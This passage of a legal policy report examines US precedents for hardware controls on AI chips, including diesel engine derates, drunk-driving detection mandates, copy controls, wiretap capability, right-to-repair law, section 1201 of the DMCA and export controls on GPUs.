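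Connecticut has the most relevant limits, because its law covers business collateral. According to FindLaw, a lender there may use "electronic self-help" only if the security agreement specifically authorises it. The lender must give 15 days' notice, describing the claimed breach and naming someone the borrower can contact. Even if the contract excludes consequential damages, a business can recover them for wrongful use, and they might include profits lost while its servers were down. Trellis reproduces a parallel rule for leased goods. Colorado also makes lenders liable for foreseeable injuries when they disable a program embedded in collateral, according to FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 4. Uniform Commercial Code § 4-9-609*.

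In other states, a business borrower might be able to waive the ban on breaching the peace. CALI's *New Article 9 (Part 3) 9-601 thru 9-706* lists the duties that borrowers cannot waive, including this ban for a lender that "takes possession of collateral". The list does not mention a lender that disables equipment in place, so a lender could argue that borrowers can waive the protection in that case.

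A lender's right to disable collateral begins with a default, so a lender cannot shut down a GPU simply because its owner is running a dangerous model. The contract largely determines what counts as a default, and it need not be a missed payment. Elvy describes a loan agreement that confined a borrower to a four-county area. When she fled to a shelter to escape an abusive husband, the lender used its tracking technology to find her car and had it repossessed. A GPU loan could similarly make running certain models a default, and a government could encourage lenders to include such a term. The lender would still decide whether to act, and constitutional due process generally does not bind a private company acting on its own.

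This approach would not cover anyone who paid cash, and it should stop working once a borrower repays the loan. But the disabling device can stay in place after repayment. In 2022 a Georgia man was stranded at night when his car would not start, and he blamed a lender's device that was still in the car two years after he had paid off the loan. A GPU loan agreement would therefore need to specify who must end the lender's access to any disabling function, and when.

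## Limits that law builds into engines, vehicles and recorders

A new diesel truck will slow down if its owner lets the exhaust fluid run out, even if the owner bought it outright. Engine makers programmed this limit in response to emissions rules. It is one of the closest precedents for the proposed controls on AI chips, because it restricts how owners can use their own machines in order to benefit other people.

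### Why diesel engines cut their own power

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form smog and damage lungs. Most makers of heavy-duty engines met the 2010 federal NOx limit with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). An SCR system sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust, where a catalyst converts most of the NOx into less harmful gases. The driver has to keep refilling the fluid tank, but the engine runs well without the fluid, so owners can save money by leaving the tank empty and polluting more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried about this incentive as early as 2001, according to NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which eight environmental groups filed jointly.

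EPA's *Control of Emissions From New Highway Vehicles and Engines* (2011) explains how a certification rule put pressure on engine makers to cut power, which Congress never told them to do. A maker cannot sell an engine until EPA certifies it, and EPA may test the engine at any setting that an owner could easily change. In 2007 EPA suggested that the level of diesel exhaust fluid might be such a setting. If so, the agency could test the engine with an empty fluid tank, and it would fail. To avoid this, a maker had to make it very unlikely that anyone would drive for long without fluid. EPA suggested designing the engine not to run without fluid, or to run badly enough to annoy the driver without endangering anyone.

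EPA clarified in December 2009 that the guidance was not binding. But a manufacturer that ignored it risked losing its certificate, and in practice manufacturers programmed their engines to warn the driver and then reduce power, which the industry calls a derate. By 2011 EPA had certified 71 SCR engine families from 11 manufacturers.

In 2023 EPA wrote a derate schedule into binding regulations, starting with model year 2027. *Inducements related to SCR* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) limits a truck that averages at least 25 mph to 65 mph when the engine detects a fault, 50 mph after 20 hours of driving and 25 mph after 164 hours. At each step, the speed falls by only 1 mph every five minutes, and the owner can clear the fault with a generic scan tool while parked. These rules are gentler than many designs makers had adopted under the guidance, some of which eventually limited trucks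 to 5 mph or prevented the engine from restarting.

### Derates that hit the wrong drivers

Early surveys found that almost everyone used the diesel exhaust fluid. California inspectors checked 69 trucks in 2010 and found proper fluid in all of them. The American Trucking Associations surveyed 12 fleets with about 2,000 SCR trucks, and none reported a derate from an empty tank. The threat of a derate may have kept the tanks full, but the fleets reported six derates that were not the drivers' fault, caused by two faulty sensors and four melted hoses.

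Drivers could cheat these systems. Navistar, which was then selling engines without SCR, hired a firm to try to defeat its competitors' systems. The firm drove one truck more than 15,000 miles with water in the fluid tank without triggering a derate. On another truck, the final 5 mph limit did not take effect as long as nobody turned the engine off for more than a few minutes. Navistar had an interest in this result, but California's own tests also found that two of three trucks failed to impose some of the limits as designed.

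False alarms later became the main complaint. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that a failed sensor can trigger a derate when the tank is full and emissions are normal, and that a sensor error in 2021 caused failures across all brands and an industry-wide recall. Transport Topics' *EPA Moves to Address DEF System Failures* reports that EPA demanded data from 14 large manufacturers in February 2026, and that its preliminary review found sensor failures were "a significant source of warranty claims". Energy Marketers of America (2026), a trade group for fuel sellers, says the manufacturers' data is not in the public rulemaking file. There is good evidence that false derates are common enough to matter, but no public figure for what share of derates are false.

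### How EPA loosened the limits

EPA acted first on existing trucks. Its August 2025 guidance called on manufacturers to release new software and replaced a limit of 5 mph after four hours with three more gradual steps, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks*. A truck now loses 15% of its torque after 10 hours and 30% after 80 hours, and slows to 25 mph after 160 hours. Farm equipment, which used to drop to idle after four hours, can have up to 100 hours. Manufacturers had made the software available for more than a million engines by July 2026, according to an EPA timeline (2026).

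In March 2026 the agency told makers they could stop using fluid-quality sensors and rely on NOx sensors instead. It also confirmed that approved updates of this kind do not count as tampering. The Small Business Administration estimated that the change would save operators $13.79 billion a year.

In July 2026, EPA (2026) proposed to end derates on new engines and use visible or audible alerts instead, because it said sudden speed losses compromise safety and productivity. Makers would have to switch by model year 2029. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) adds that the agency is considering letting makers make the same change to engines already in use. As of November 16, 2026, fleets were still waiting for a final rule, according to Clark (2026) in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

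Critics doubt that alerts will work. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Heavy Duty NOx Standards* (2026) calls the plan "basically an honor system", because the alerts would last 90 seconds and a driver could ignore them without penalty. EPA relied partly on studies of seat-belt reminders, but Energy Marketers of America convincingly answers that buckling a belt is free and protects the driver, whereas repairing an SCR system can take days and mostly protects other people.

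Nobody knows how much pollution the change would cause. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) projects about 30,600 extra tons of NOx in 2030 from the whole proposal, but that figure excludes any effect of removing derates. The environmental groups calculate that if 2% of heavy-duty vehicles ran without fluid, the extra pollution would cause 16,200 to 37,300 premature deaths by 2055. The 2% is an assumption, so the estimate mainly shows that a small amount of cheating could do a lot of harm.

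The fuel sellers propose keeping a mild, delayed derate for cases where the engine reliably detects an empty tank, the wrong fluid or tampering, and using only alerts for suspected sensor faults. They sell exhaust fluid, so they benefit if drivers keep buying it, but their compromise deals with the false alarms and keeps the deterrent. EPA has asked for comment on keeping one or two modest steps.

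### The ban on tampering

A derate is of little use if the owner can remove it. The Clean Air Act therefore forbids anyone, including owners and mechanics, from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's required emission controls after sale (42 U.S.C. 7522). A separate clause forbids making, selling or installing parts whose main effect is to defeat the controls. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for an owner who tampers and up to $25,000 for a manufacturer or dealer, before adjustment for inflation.

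Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges under another part of the Act, which makes it a crime to tamper with a required monitoring device. They argued that a truck's onboard diagnostic system was such a device. In one case, described in the Justice Department's *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and Its Owner Pay $10M*, Rudy's Performance Parts received a $2.4 million criminal fine and three years' probation. Its owner, who had admitted tampering with about 300 diesel trucks, received a $600,000 fine and probation.

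On January 21, 2026, the Justice Department stopped pursuing criminal charges for tampering with diesel emissions controls. It cited sound enforcement and efficient use of resources, and left civil penalties available, according to the announcement quoted in CDLLife's *DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges for diesel deletes and tunes* (2026). Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, also argued in an internal memo that such tampering is not a crime under the Clean Air Act. Federal prosecutors and EPA lawyers had concluded the opposite, according to a CBS report summarised in Car Dealership Guy News' *DOJ pulls back on criminal cases tied to emissions defeat devices* (2026). Cowboy State Daily's *Department Of Justice Halts Federal Diesel 'Delete' Prosecutions* (2026) reports that prosecutors also received orders to drop pending cases. In March a court granted an unopposed request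 from Rudy's law firm, Sidley (2026), to end the company's probation early and cancel its unpaid criminal fines.

Congress did not amend the Clean Air Act during this period. A trucker who removes emissions controls still breaks the law, but faces a much smaller risk of punishment than in 2024. A ban on disabling AI chip safeguards would likewise deter people only if the government of the day wanted to enforce it.

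### Cars that check whether the driver is drunk

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (2021) orders the Department of Transportation to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new passenger cars. The system must monitor the driver's performance or measure blood alcohol passively, meaning without requiring the driver to blow into a tube, and must "prevent or limit" driving if it detects impairment.

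"Safeguard" would be a more accurate term for this than "kill switch", the term opponents use, because the section does not require a remote connection or give the police any way to stop a car. But the section does not specify who may see the data, and remote commands could presumably be added later to a car that can already disable itself.

The department missed its November 2024 deadline to issue the rule. By then its road safety agency, NHTSA, had published only an early request for information, and it still had not proposed a standard at the start of 2026. The Act requires any standard to be practicable and objective, which is difficult for a detector that has to test millions of sober people. If drivers made 500 million trips a day and the system wrongly blocked one trip in 10,000, it would stop 50,000 trips by sober drivers every day, including some to a hospital.

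Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has twice tried to cut off funding for the mandate. The House rejected the first attempt by 229 votes to 201 in November 2023, and the second by 268 to 164 in January 2026. House support for the mandate therefore grew between the two votes, although drivers had not yet had to use the system. Other members have introduced bills to repeal the section.

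An earlier federal mandate led carmakers to fit most 1974 models with an interlock that prevented the car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could trigger it. Congress banned the requirement that same year, and federal law still prohibits NHTSA from reinstating it.

Court-ordered ignition interlocks have fared much better. These breath testers keep a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, and every state has a law providing for them. A court or licensing agency normally orders one for a fixed period after a drunk-driving offence, and the offender usually pays for it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports that interlocks reduce repeat offences by about 70% while installed. They burden drivers more each day than section 24220 would, but only drivers who have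 had a chance to contest the finding against them.

Some states are extending this approach to speeding. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts order speed limiters for certain drivers convicted of extreme speeding. The European Union requires speed assistance in all new cars, whatever the driver's record, but lets drivers override it or switch it off. A legislature can therefore make a limit tolerable by imposing a strict one only on proven offenders, or by applying one to everyone and letting them refuse it. The first option is probably more useful for dangerous AI models, though it works only after someone has identified the offender.

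### Copy controls in recorders

Congress has also required recording equipment to limit what its owner can copy. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, digital audio recorders must include a system that allows copies of an original recording but blocks copies of those copies. In return, consumers gained protection from copyright suits over noncommercial home copying, and record companies and musicians gained a royalty on recorders and blank media.

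The Audio Home Recording Act's copy-control mandate remained in force but soon had little effect. It covers only devices designed or marketed mainly for making digital audio recordings, which excludes ordinary computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the Act because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. People then moved their music collections to computers, which were not required to count copies. A mandate limited to data-centre chips could fail in the same way if AI work moved to gaming GPUs.

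Section 1201(k) of the copyright code, which Congress added in 1998, has required new analog VHS recorders since 2000 to respond to a copy-protection signal that distorts the picture on an unauthorised copy. Congress named the technology in the statute, which left little room for dispute about what makers had to build. It also protected owners by forbidding studios to use the signal to stop people taping ordinary free broadcasts and by allowing people to resell older recorders.

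Apart from the VHS rule, the same 1998 law does not require makers of electronics or computers to design their products to respond to any particular copy control. It does restrict people from breaking digital locks, including for some repairs.

### Wiretap capability in phone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in 1994, requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. It regulates the network, not the customer's phone, so a customer normally cannot tell the capability exists.

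The Act separates the capability to wiretap from the legal power to use it. Law enforcement agencies may not require a specific design or prohibit a carrier from adopting any equipment or service. A wiretap on a carrier's premises needs a court order or other lawful authorisation, and a carrier employee must activate it. A carrier does not have to decrypt messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

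CALEA also treated existing equipment more fairly than most proposals for AI chips do. For equipment installed by the start of 1995, the government had to pay for the necessary changes or treat the equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Congress authorised $500 million for these changes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later extended the duty to broadband and internet phone providers, and a federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2006.

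The wiretap capability that CALEA requires has created a security risk. In 2024, news organisations reported that hackers linked to China had reached systems that American carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. CALEA's rules on who may activate a wiretap constrain the police and the carriers but do not stop an intruder who gets into the system. NVIDIA cites the same risk in objecting to kill switches in GPUs.

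### Why a court struck down the broadcast flag

In 2003 the FCC tried to require a copy control, although no statute mentioned one. Broadcasters feared that viewers would share digital television programmes over the internet, so the FCC ordered that digital television receivers made from July 1, 2005 obey the "broadcast flag", a marker in the signal that would tell a device to limit copying. Libraries and consumer groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in *American Library Association v. FCC* in May 2005, before the requirement took effect.

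The court first asked whether Congress had given the FCC power over the subject, because an agency has only the powers that Congress delegates to it. The FCC could not point to a specific provision on copy controls, so it relied on its "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to do what it needs to carry out its other duties. The FCC can use that power only if the subject falls within its general authority over communication by wire and radio, and the rule is reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that Congress has assigned to it.

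The FCC argued that a television is covered because the statute's definition of radio communication includes "apparatus". The court replied that the definition covers apparatus only in connection with a transmission. The flag restricted what a television could do with a programme after the transmission was over, and did not affect how it received the broadcast. The rule therefore failed the first condition, and the court did not need to decide the second.

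History supported this reading. In its seventy years, the FCC had never claimed such broad power over receivers, and when Congress wanted the agency to regulate them, it passed specific laws, such as a 1962 act on the channels that televisions must be able to receive. The FCC also pointed out that no statute prohibited the rule, but the court answered that silence from Congress does not give an agency power.

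An agency that wanted to control AI chips after sale could easily make the same mistake, because power over a chip's sale, or over the network it connects to, does not necessarily include power over the computations its owner runs later. Courts would also give the agency less help today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

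Under the ruling, some controls on later use may not need their own statute. No statute mentioned derates, but the Clean Air Act clearly makes EPA responsible for how engines perform on the road, and EPA could refuse to certify an engine that would fail there. No agency has comparable certification power over AI chips sold within the United States, so a federal mandate for those chips would probably need Congress to specify which function makers must include and who may use it after sale.

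### Printers that refuse to make guns

State legislators are now considering controls that would have to recognise what a machine's owner is making. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring 3D printers to block the production of guns, and Washington State's House Bill 2321 proposed a similar duty. California's Assembly Bill 2047, as introduced in February, would have the state approve detection software, ban the sale of printers without it from 2029, and make it a crime for owners to disable the software.

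Blocking copies is easier than blocking printed guns, because a recorder only has to detect a marker. A 3D printer receives instructions for moving its nozzle, and many gun parts resemble ordinary tubes, springs and brackets. Someone could also alter a file slightly, divide it into pieces, or build a printer from parts and run free software on it. A detector would miss guns unless it was strict, and then it would probably block many harmless objects. Software meant to recognise dangerous AI work from the arithmetic on a chip would face much the same trade-off, since harmful and harmless models use the same operations.

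### Why some mandates lasted

Of the mandates that failed, only the broadcast flag failed for lack of legal authority. The seat-belt interlock was lawful, and no court has found diesel derates unlawful. Both lost political support because they inconvenienced people who were obeying the law, including drivers who had put groceries on a seat. Copy controls and wiretap capability have attracted less anger, probably because most people never notice them. Ignition interlocks are very noticeable, but voters have little sympathy for the drivers who have to use them.

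These cases are few, and politics affects them in other ways too. Derates lasted about fifteen years before EPA proposed to abolish them, and a different administration might have fixed the sensors instead. Still, the rate of false alarms seems at least as important as the legal basis.

The effect of a false alarm on AI chips would depend on how many the owner has. Suppose one licence renewal in 10,000 fails by mistake. A company with 100,000 GPUs would lose about ten in each round of renewals and hardly notice. Someone with a single GPU would rarely be affected, but a failure would leave them with none. An error that struck every chip at once, as the 2021 sensor fault did across diesel brands, would shut down both owners.

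## Makers' control after sale and the owner's right to repair

When a faulty limit stops a modern device, the repair often needs software that only the maker can supply, so the owner still depends on the maker after the sale. US law restricts that dependence in some ways and protects it in others. The same rules would determine what the owner of a locked AI chip could do about the lock.

### What the buyer gets

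The buyer of a tractor or a GPU owns the physical object and can resell it or take it apart. The software inside is usually licensed, meaning the buyer may use a copy on the maker's terms. Copyright law gives the owner of a copy rights that a licensee lacks, such as the right to resell it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a customer is a licensee rather than an owner of the copy if the maker calls the agreement a licence, significantly restricts transfer and puts notable limits on use. Makers can meet that test by drafting their terms carefully.

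Patents used to give makers another form of control. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark, and it put a chip in each cartridge to prevent reuse. Other companies acquired the empty cartridges, bypassed the chip, and refilled and resold them. Lexmark sued for patent infringement. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that selling an item ends the seller's patent rights in it, whatever conditions the seller attaches. As an example, the Court said that a shop that restores used cars could hardly operate if every company with a patent on a part could sue it.

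Lexmark could still sue customers who broke their promise, but only under contract law, and a contract generally does not bind someone else who later buys the used cartridge. The Court did not order Lexmark to remove its chip, and the ruling did not affect software licences. NVIDIA's ban on using gaming GPUs in data centres is in the licence for the driver, the software that lets a computer operate the GPU. NVIDIA could not bring a patent claim over how a buyer uses the card, but it could argue that the buyer had broken the driver licence.

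### Breaking a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is normally copyrighted, so owners can break the law by bypassing a lock on the software in their own machines.

A separate rule bans making, importing or offering a product or service if its main purpose is to defeat such a lock, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose.

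Courts disagree about whether section 1201 covers locks that have little to do with copying. Lexmark also sued a company that made substitute cartridge chips, and in 2004 the Sixth Circuit ruled against Lexmark, partly because the lock only controlled whether the printer would work, and anyone who bought the printer could already read its software. That same year, in a case about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit required some connection to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010.

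An offline licence on a GPU mainly controls whether the hardware will compute, so an owner could argue that section 1201 does not protect the licence. The argument would be much weaker if the firmware stayed encrypted until the chip had checked its licence.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of particular classes of work from the ban on circumvention. The current exemptions took effect in October 2024 under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). They cover repair of consumer devices, vehicles and farm machines, medical devices, and some commercial kitchen equipment, but not commercial equipment in general. A gaming GPU probably counts as a consumer device, but a data-centre GPU almost certainly does not.

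Even the consumer exemption is limited, because it defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications. The owner of a gaming GPU could therefore bypass a firmware lock to fix a failed licence meter, but removing a working meter would probably not count as repair, because the chip left the factory with it.

An exemption also does not lift the ban on tools for bypassing locks. A farmer may lawfully bypass the lock on a tractor to repair it, but a company that sells the farmer software to do so can still be liable, and few farmers can write that software themselves. Since 2018 the exemptions have not required owners to do the work personally, but the tool ban also covers services, so a repair shop that bypasses locks for customers takes a legal risk.

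Some of the permanent exceptions Congress wrote are broader. One allows people who test a computer's security with its owner's permission to develop tools for that testing as well. GPU owners might claim this exception by arguing that a remote lock is a security flaw, an argument NVIDIA makes against kill switches. But the exception does not cover testing that breaks another law, so an anti-tampering rule for chips would defeat the claim.

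Another exception lets people disable a function that collects personal information about their online activities without giving them conspicuous notice. It would probably not cover location verification, because a chip's location is not an online activity. A maker could also avoid the exception by giving that notice.

The three-year exemptions expire unless the Librarian renews them. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed on October 28, 2026 to renew all but one for the three years from October 2027. Opponents objected to renewing the remaining exemption, which covers medical device repair, so its supporters must make their case again. DOTmed, a trade publication, reports that a challenge to the original exemption is on appeal. The Office is also considering new repair exemptions, with the first comments due on December 7. A buyer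 who expects to use a chip for five years cannot be sure that an exemption will last that long.

### The FTC's case against Deere

Competition law can sometimes require a company to supply repair tools. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, sued the tractor maker Deere, and five states later joined the case. According to the FTC, Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and had supplied it only to authorised dealers. The FTC alleged that Deere had unlawfully monopolised the repair market.

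The parties filed a settlement on July 8, 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere, for ten years, to offer owners and independent repairers tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. These include a tool for "disabling and resetting any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" to permit a repair. Owners will also be able to link new electronic parts to a machine and restore an engine to full power after an emissions shutdown. Deere must enable them to reprogram and diagnose machines offline by the end of 2026.

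Ferguson (2026), who dissented when the FTC sued Deere and later became the agency's chairman, said the settlement gave farmers real benefits. The order has no legal force until the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, but Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. In a separate case, farmers negotiated a $99 million settlement with Deere. The judge in that case has called the settlement fair, and the class should include more than 200,000 members, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval*.

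The FTC settlement is a useful model for a repair rule but a weak precedent against other makers. Deere did not admit breaking the law, and no court decided whether it had. The FTC's theory also applies only to a company that gained or kept a monopoly by unlawful means. A chip designer that withheld an unlocking tool because a statute required it to would have a much better defence than Deere did.

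### State repair laws and parts pairing

Bode (2026), a writer for the technology site Techdirt, counts eight states that have passed repair laws and reports that legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 repair bills in 2026. The count of eight leaves out Maine, which has a vehicle repair law. State repair laws generally require makers to give owners and independent shops the parts, manuals and tools that authorised repairers get.

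So far, state officials have done little to enforce the laws. Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, has sued three equipment makers in what seem to be the first suits under Colorado's repair laws. According to Bode, they are Toast, which supplies restaurant payment terminals, and the camera makers Owl Labs and Blackmagic Design. Acme says the companies made it very hard to get the parts, manuals and firmware needed for repairs. The suit against Toast could show how well the law works for business equipment, which many other states' electronics laws exclude.

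Oregon's 2024 law was the first to restrict parts pairing, in which software links a component to one particular device. A paired phone may not work with a replacement screen or battery, or may lose some functions, even if the part came from an identical phone. For consumer electronics made after January 1, 2025, Oregon bars makers from using pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce the device's performance or display misleading warnings about the part. Colorado adopted similar limits later that year.

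Oregon's limit would not prevent a maker from selling a gaming GPU with a 90-day licence, because the licence stops the whole card regardless of who supplied its parts. A safeguard that disabled the card after someone replaced its cooling fan, as tamper-response designs could, would be much harder to defend.

The European Union's 2024 repair directive, which took effect in member states' law on July 31, 2026, restricts software locks more broadly. It bars makers from using contract terms, hardware or software to impede the repair of listed products, including servers. But a maker can justify a lock by "legitimate and objective factors", which would presumably include a legal duty to install it. The directive also mainly protects consumers, and a company that runs a data centre is not a consumer.

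### Remote access to cars in Massachusetts

Independent car mechanics increasingly need data that cars send wirelessly to their makers. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) reports a survey of independent shops in which 88% of the mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked software tools. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly all work for groups that campaign for repair rights, and shops with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true figure could be lower.

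Massachusetts voters approved a law on access to car data in 2020. According to Nelson Mullins' *2026 Shaping Up to Be Big Year*, cars sold in the state with a wireless data system must have a standard, open platform that gives owners and the repair shops they choose access to mechanical data. The law also covers sending commands to the car, which worried federal regulators more than access to the data did.

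In June 2023 the road safety agency NHTSA (2023) told carmakers that federal safety law overrode the Massachusetts right-to-repair law. It argued that open remote access could let an attacker control steering, acceleration or braking, possibly in many cars at once.

Two months later, NHTSA accepted a compromise based on the state attorney general's view that makers could comply by providing access only from close to the car, for example over Bluetooth. NHTSA agreed that federal law would not override this approach, because an attacker could not use it to reach many cars at once. It added that makers and their dealers were not necessarily a smaller cybersecurity risk than independent shops.

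Carmakers continued to fight the law in court, but a federal judge rejected their trade association's challenge in February 2025, ruling that the association lacked standing to sue and had not proved a conflict with federal law (MLex, *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked*, 2025). When the First Circuit heard the appeal a year later, one judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the law, and the panel urged mediation (Bigelow, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*, 2026). The attorney general refused to mediate. The court had still not ruled by August 24, 2026 (Bigelow and Wilson, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*, 2026).

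The industry is also challenging Maine's similar law, which gives makers until September 2027 to provide a platform. A federal repair bill is advancing in Congress, but a House committee removed its provisions on wireless data in May 2026.

Applied to AI chips, NHTSA's reasoning supports giving owners repair access at the machine, where a mistake or an attack affects only that machine. It also counts against any system that could stop thousands of GPUs by remote command, even if only the maker or the government could use it. An offline licence that the owner loads from physical media avoids part of this risk, although someone who stole the issuer's signing key could still forge licences.

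### Makers that disabled or slowed devices already sold

Some makers have used software to disable or slow products after selling them. Samsung had good reason to do so in 2016, because the batteries in its Galaxy Note 7 phones could catch fire. It recalled the phones and offered customers a refund or exchange. More than 93% of the US phones had come back by December, when Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging. Verizon, a mobile carrier, at first refused to distribute the update because some customers might have had no other phone to call for help in an emergency.

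US recall law made it illegal to sell the recalled phones but did not oblige owners to give them up, so Samsung's authority to disable them had to rest mainly on the software terms that customers had accepted. No court seems to have ruled on whether those terms allowed the update. A customer who sued would have struggled to prove much financial loss, because Samsung was still offering a refund.

Apple's position was weaker because it did not clearly tell customers what it was doing. An iPhone update in January 2017 reduced the peak performance of phones with worn batteries, to prevent sudden shutdowns. Apple acknowledged this only in December, after outside tests showed that the phones had slowed. It apologised, cut the price of battery replacements and later let owners turn the throttling off.

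iPhone owners sued Apple under computer-intrusion laws, which forbid damaging a computer without authorisation, and for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. They argued that agreeing to install an update did not mean agreeing to a slower phone. The court allowed those claims to proceed, and in 2020 Apple agreed to pay owners between $310 million and $500 million. It paid another $113 million to settle claims by a group of states that it had misled consumers. Apple did not admit wrongdoing, so the owners' theory about consent remains plausible but not firmly established.

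Owners could bring the same claims as in the Apple case against a maker that throttled their existing GPUs through a firmware update, unless the maker had explained the change and they had agreed to it. A statute authorising the update could protect the maker, though owners might then challenge the statute. Limits that buyers know about when they pay, such as the one NVIDIA put on cryptocurrency mining in some gaming GPUs, are much easier to defend.

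In Ukraine, a remote lock seems to have protected the owner. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had stolen nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a Deere dealership in Melitopol. Some of it travelled about 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. The thieves had no right to use the machines and the dealer presumably wanted them locked, so the legal theory is as simple as it is for anti-theft locks on phones. The episode suggests that the technology could also lock out a farmer who had paid for a machine, but it does not establish that Deere had the right to do that.

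### Which repair exemptions would protect a chip safeguard

Repair laws usually contain exemptions that let makers keep some functions locked. The wording of these exemptions varies, and the differences would matter greatly for a legally required safeguard in AI chips. The table applies four exemptions to one such safeguard, a 90-day licence. The farm-equipment rules would not apply to GPUs, but legislators could copy their wording.

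| Rule | What it leaves out | Would that protect the licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 repair exemption for consumer devices | Changes that go beyond the original specifications | Yes, if the chip had the licence when new |
| New York's electronics repair law | Codes that override security features; equipment sold only to businesses | Yes, whether or not the law requires the licence |
| Colorado's farm equipment repair law | Changes that put a machine permanently out of compliance with safety or emissions law | Probably, if courts treat the chip mandate as a safety law |
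| FTC's order against Deere | Anything that would make Deere break another law | Yes, if the mandate forbids makers to supply an override |

New York's exemption is the broadest and perhaps the easiest to abuse, because a maker could describe almost any lock as a security feature. The Deere order's wording is narrower and would not excuse a maker that locked its chips voluntarily or to please a government that had no power to require the lock. It also would not clearly cover NVIDIA's monitoring requirement for foreign cloud companies, because that is only a condition of doing business.

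An exemption for emissions controls would not cover a chip licence. Exemptions for anti-theft features would cover a safeguard only if it was meant to stop thieves. Some of these apply only to locks that the owner has set, so they could not cover a licence that an official can refuse to renew.

These exemptions mostly excuse the maker from helping with a bypass, without necessarily making the bypass illegal. If owners of data-centre GPUs bypassed the licence themselves, a state repair law would rarely penalise them, and section 1201 might not either if a court decided that the lock controlled hardware and not a copyrighted work. Section 1201 also leaves most enforcement to private suits, and its criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for financial gain. Congress would therefore need an anti-tampering rule for chips, like the one for emissions controls, to regulate owners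 directly.

Such a rule would need its own provision for repair, because a federal mandate would override any conflicting state repair law and could leave the owner of a faulty chip without the state's protection or a federal substitute. Congress could borrow from the Deere order and let repairers disable the lock temporarily, but a person could then keep a GPU permanently "under repair" while using it to run a prohibited model. A repair licence that allowed only a small amount of computation would deal with most of this risk, at least for large training jobs. It would work less well against someone running a finished model, which takes much less computation than training.

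## Export controls on AI chips

Export law already gives the US government considerable control over AI chips abroad, even after they are sold. A company in Malaysia that owns a rack of GPUs may still need US government permission to resell them, send them to another country or put them to a new use. The law barely applies to someone who buys GPUs in Texas and runs them there.

### How conditions follow a chip abroad

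The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports, which send an item out of the United States; reexports, which send it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change its user or its use within a single foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which of these need a licence and sets out the rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

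Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its technical classification, destination, end user and end use. Most advanced AI chips fall under classification 3A090, which is based mainly on processing performance, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Factories in Taiwan make most of NVIDIA's chips, but the regulations also cover items made and shipped outside the United States if they depend on certain US technology or software.

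When BIS approves a transaction, it can attach licence conditions that confine chips to a named site, exclude certain users or require regular reports. The exporter must meet these conditions, except any that the licence assigns to someone else, such as the buyer. BIS can also set requirements that apply before shipment. Since January 2026, for example, an independent laboratory in the United States has had to test NVIDIA's H200 GPU before exporters can ship it for sale in China.

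Export law can also bind later buyers who never agreed to anything. The regulations forbid anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item that they know was exported unlawfully. Lexmark's contracts could not bind later buyers of its used printer cartridges in this way. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. US officials cannot arrest a broker in Shenzhen, however, so the practical threat is usually that BIS will cut the broker off from American goods.

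BIS can require a company to get a licence for particular products, destinations or customers without publishing a rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. NVIDIA received one on April 9, 2025 that required a licence to ship the H20 to China, a GPU it had designed for that market to stay within the published limits. The company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS must write to each competitor separately or publish a rule.

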